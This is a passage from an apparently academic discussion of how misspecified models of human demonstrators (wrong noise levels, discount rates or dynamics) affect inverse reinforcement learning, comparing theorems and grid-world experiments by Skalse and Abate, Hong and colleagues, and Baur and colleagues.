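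A wrong noise level should only rescale the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also points out, but this assumes plenty of data and no other source of evidence. The result for demonstrations came from a learner with one demonstration per grid, given by someone who acted almost at random. Even a learner who knew the true noise level could have learned little from it. Baur and colleagues do not report results for such a learner, so we cannot tell from the scores how much harm came from the wrong assumption and how much from worse data.

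The combined scores show that trusting a source too much does some harm of its own. On the cliff grid, a learner with only ratings and stop signals scored 72.1. Adding preferences and a demonstration that it trusted too much lowered the score to 38.1. When a learner combines sources, the assumed noise level also determines each source's weight, so getting it wrong does more than rescale the reward.

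### Does the worst case matter?

Hong and colleagues consider their worst-case demonstrator too contrived to be likely in practice, and they see their experiments as a reason to keep improving models of people. Skalse and Abate argue that if even tiny errors can spoil the inference, it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee that inferred rewards are accurate in the real world. Any guarantee requires further assumptions about either the demonstrator or the reward. Skalse and Abate do not estimate how often failures occur.

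The objection that the theorems are contrived fits Hong and colleagues' spikes, but it applies less to the theorems on discount rates and dynamics, which require only a slightly short-sighted or mistaken demonstrator, like those in the grids. These theorems do require an unusual reward, such as one in which a large penalty and a large benefit nearly cancel. The grids contained no such rewards, so the smooth errors there neither confirm nor contradict these theorems.

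Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone who relies on their positive theorem where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other data, and using optimisers that allow for errors in the reward. The results of Baur and colleagues support combining data for three of their four kinds of feedback, but also show that trusting a source too much can make things worse.

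### Robustness on likely rewards

Skalse and Abate's weaker standard requires robustness only on a set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in this set, robustness ensures that at least one reward in the set fits the behaviour and that all such rewards are within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. So if the set contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner that picks a fitting reward from the set whenever there is one has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

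In the two-action example with $\alpha=1$, suppose that people's preferences between A and B follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only 3.2 percent of these preferences are smaller than 0.04 in magnitude. If every demonstrator's log-odds stay within 0.04 of the model's, the learner will therefore rank the actions correctly with a probability of at least 96.8 percent. The worst case can still occur, but only for people who hardly care which action they take.

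This example does not quite meet the formal definition, which requires true and inferred rewards to come from the same set. If someone prefers B by 0.05 and has a habit that favours A by 0.04, the learner infers a preference for B of 0.01. The ranking is right, but the inferred preference is too weak to belong to the set. Skalse and Abate note that the condition causing this problem can be dropped for some learners. In this example, letting the learner consider weak preferences too is enough.

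The damage from a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics depends on which rewards are likely. Considering only simple rewards could exclude many artificial counterexamples. But if one person in ten has a reward with large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, a set that excludes such rewards cannot give a guarantee with a probability above 90 percent.

The probability in this guarantee accounts only for uncertainty about what people want, with the rule that turns their wants into behaviour held fixed. One could treat that rule as uncertain too. If there is a 95 percent chance that the true reward is in the likely set, and a 90 percent chance that the demonstrator follows a rule to which the model is robust, then the chance that both hold is at least 85 percent. None of these experiments can provide an estimate of the second probability, because the researchers chose the errors themselves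 instead of sampling them from real people.
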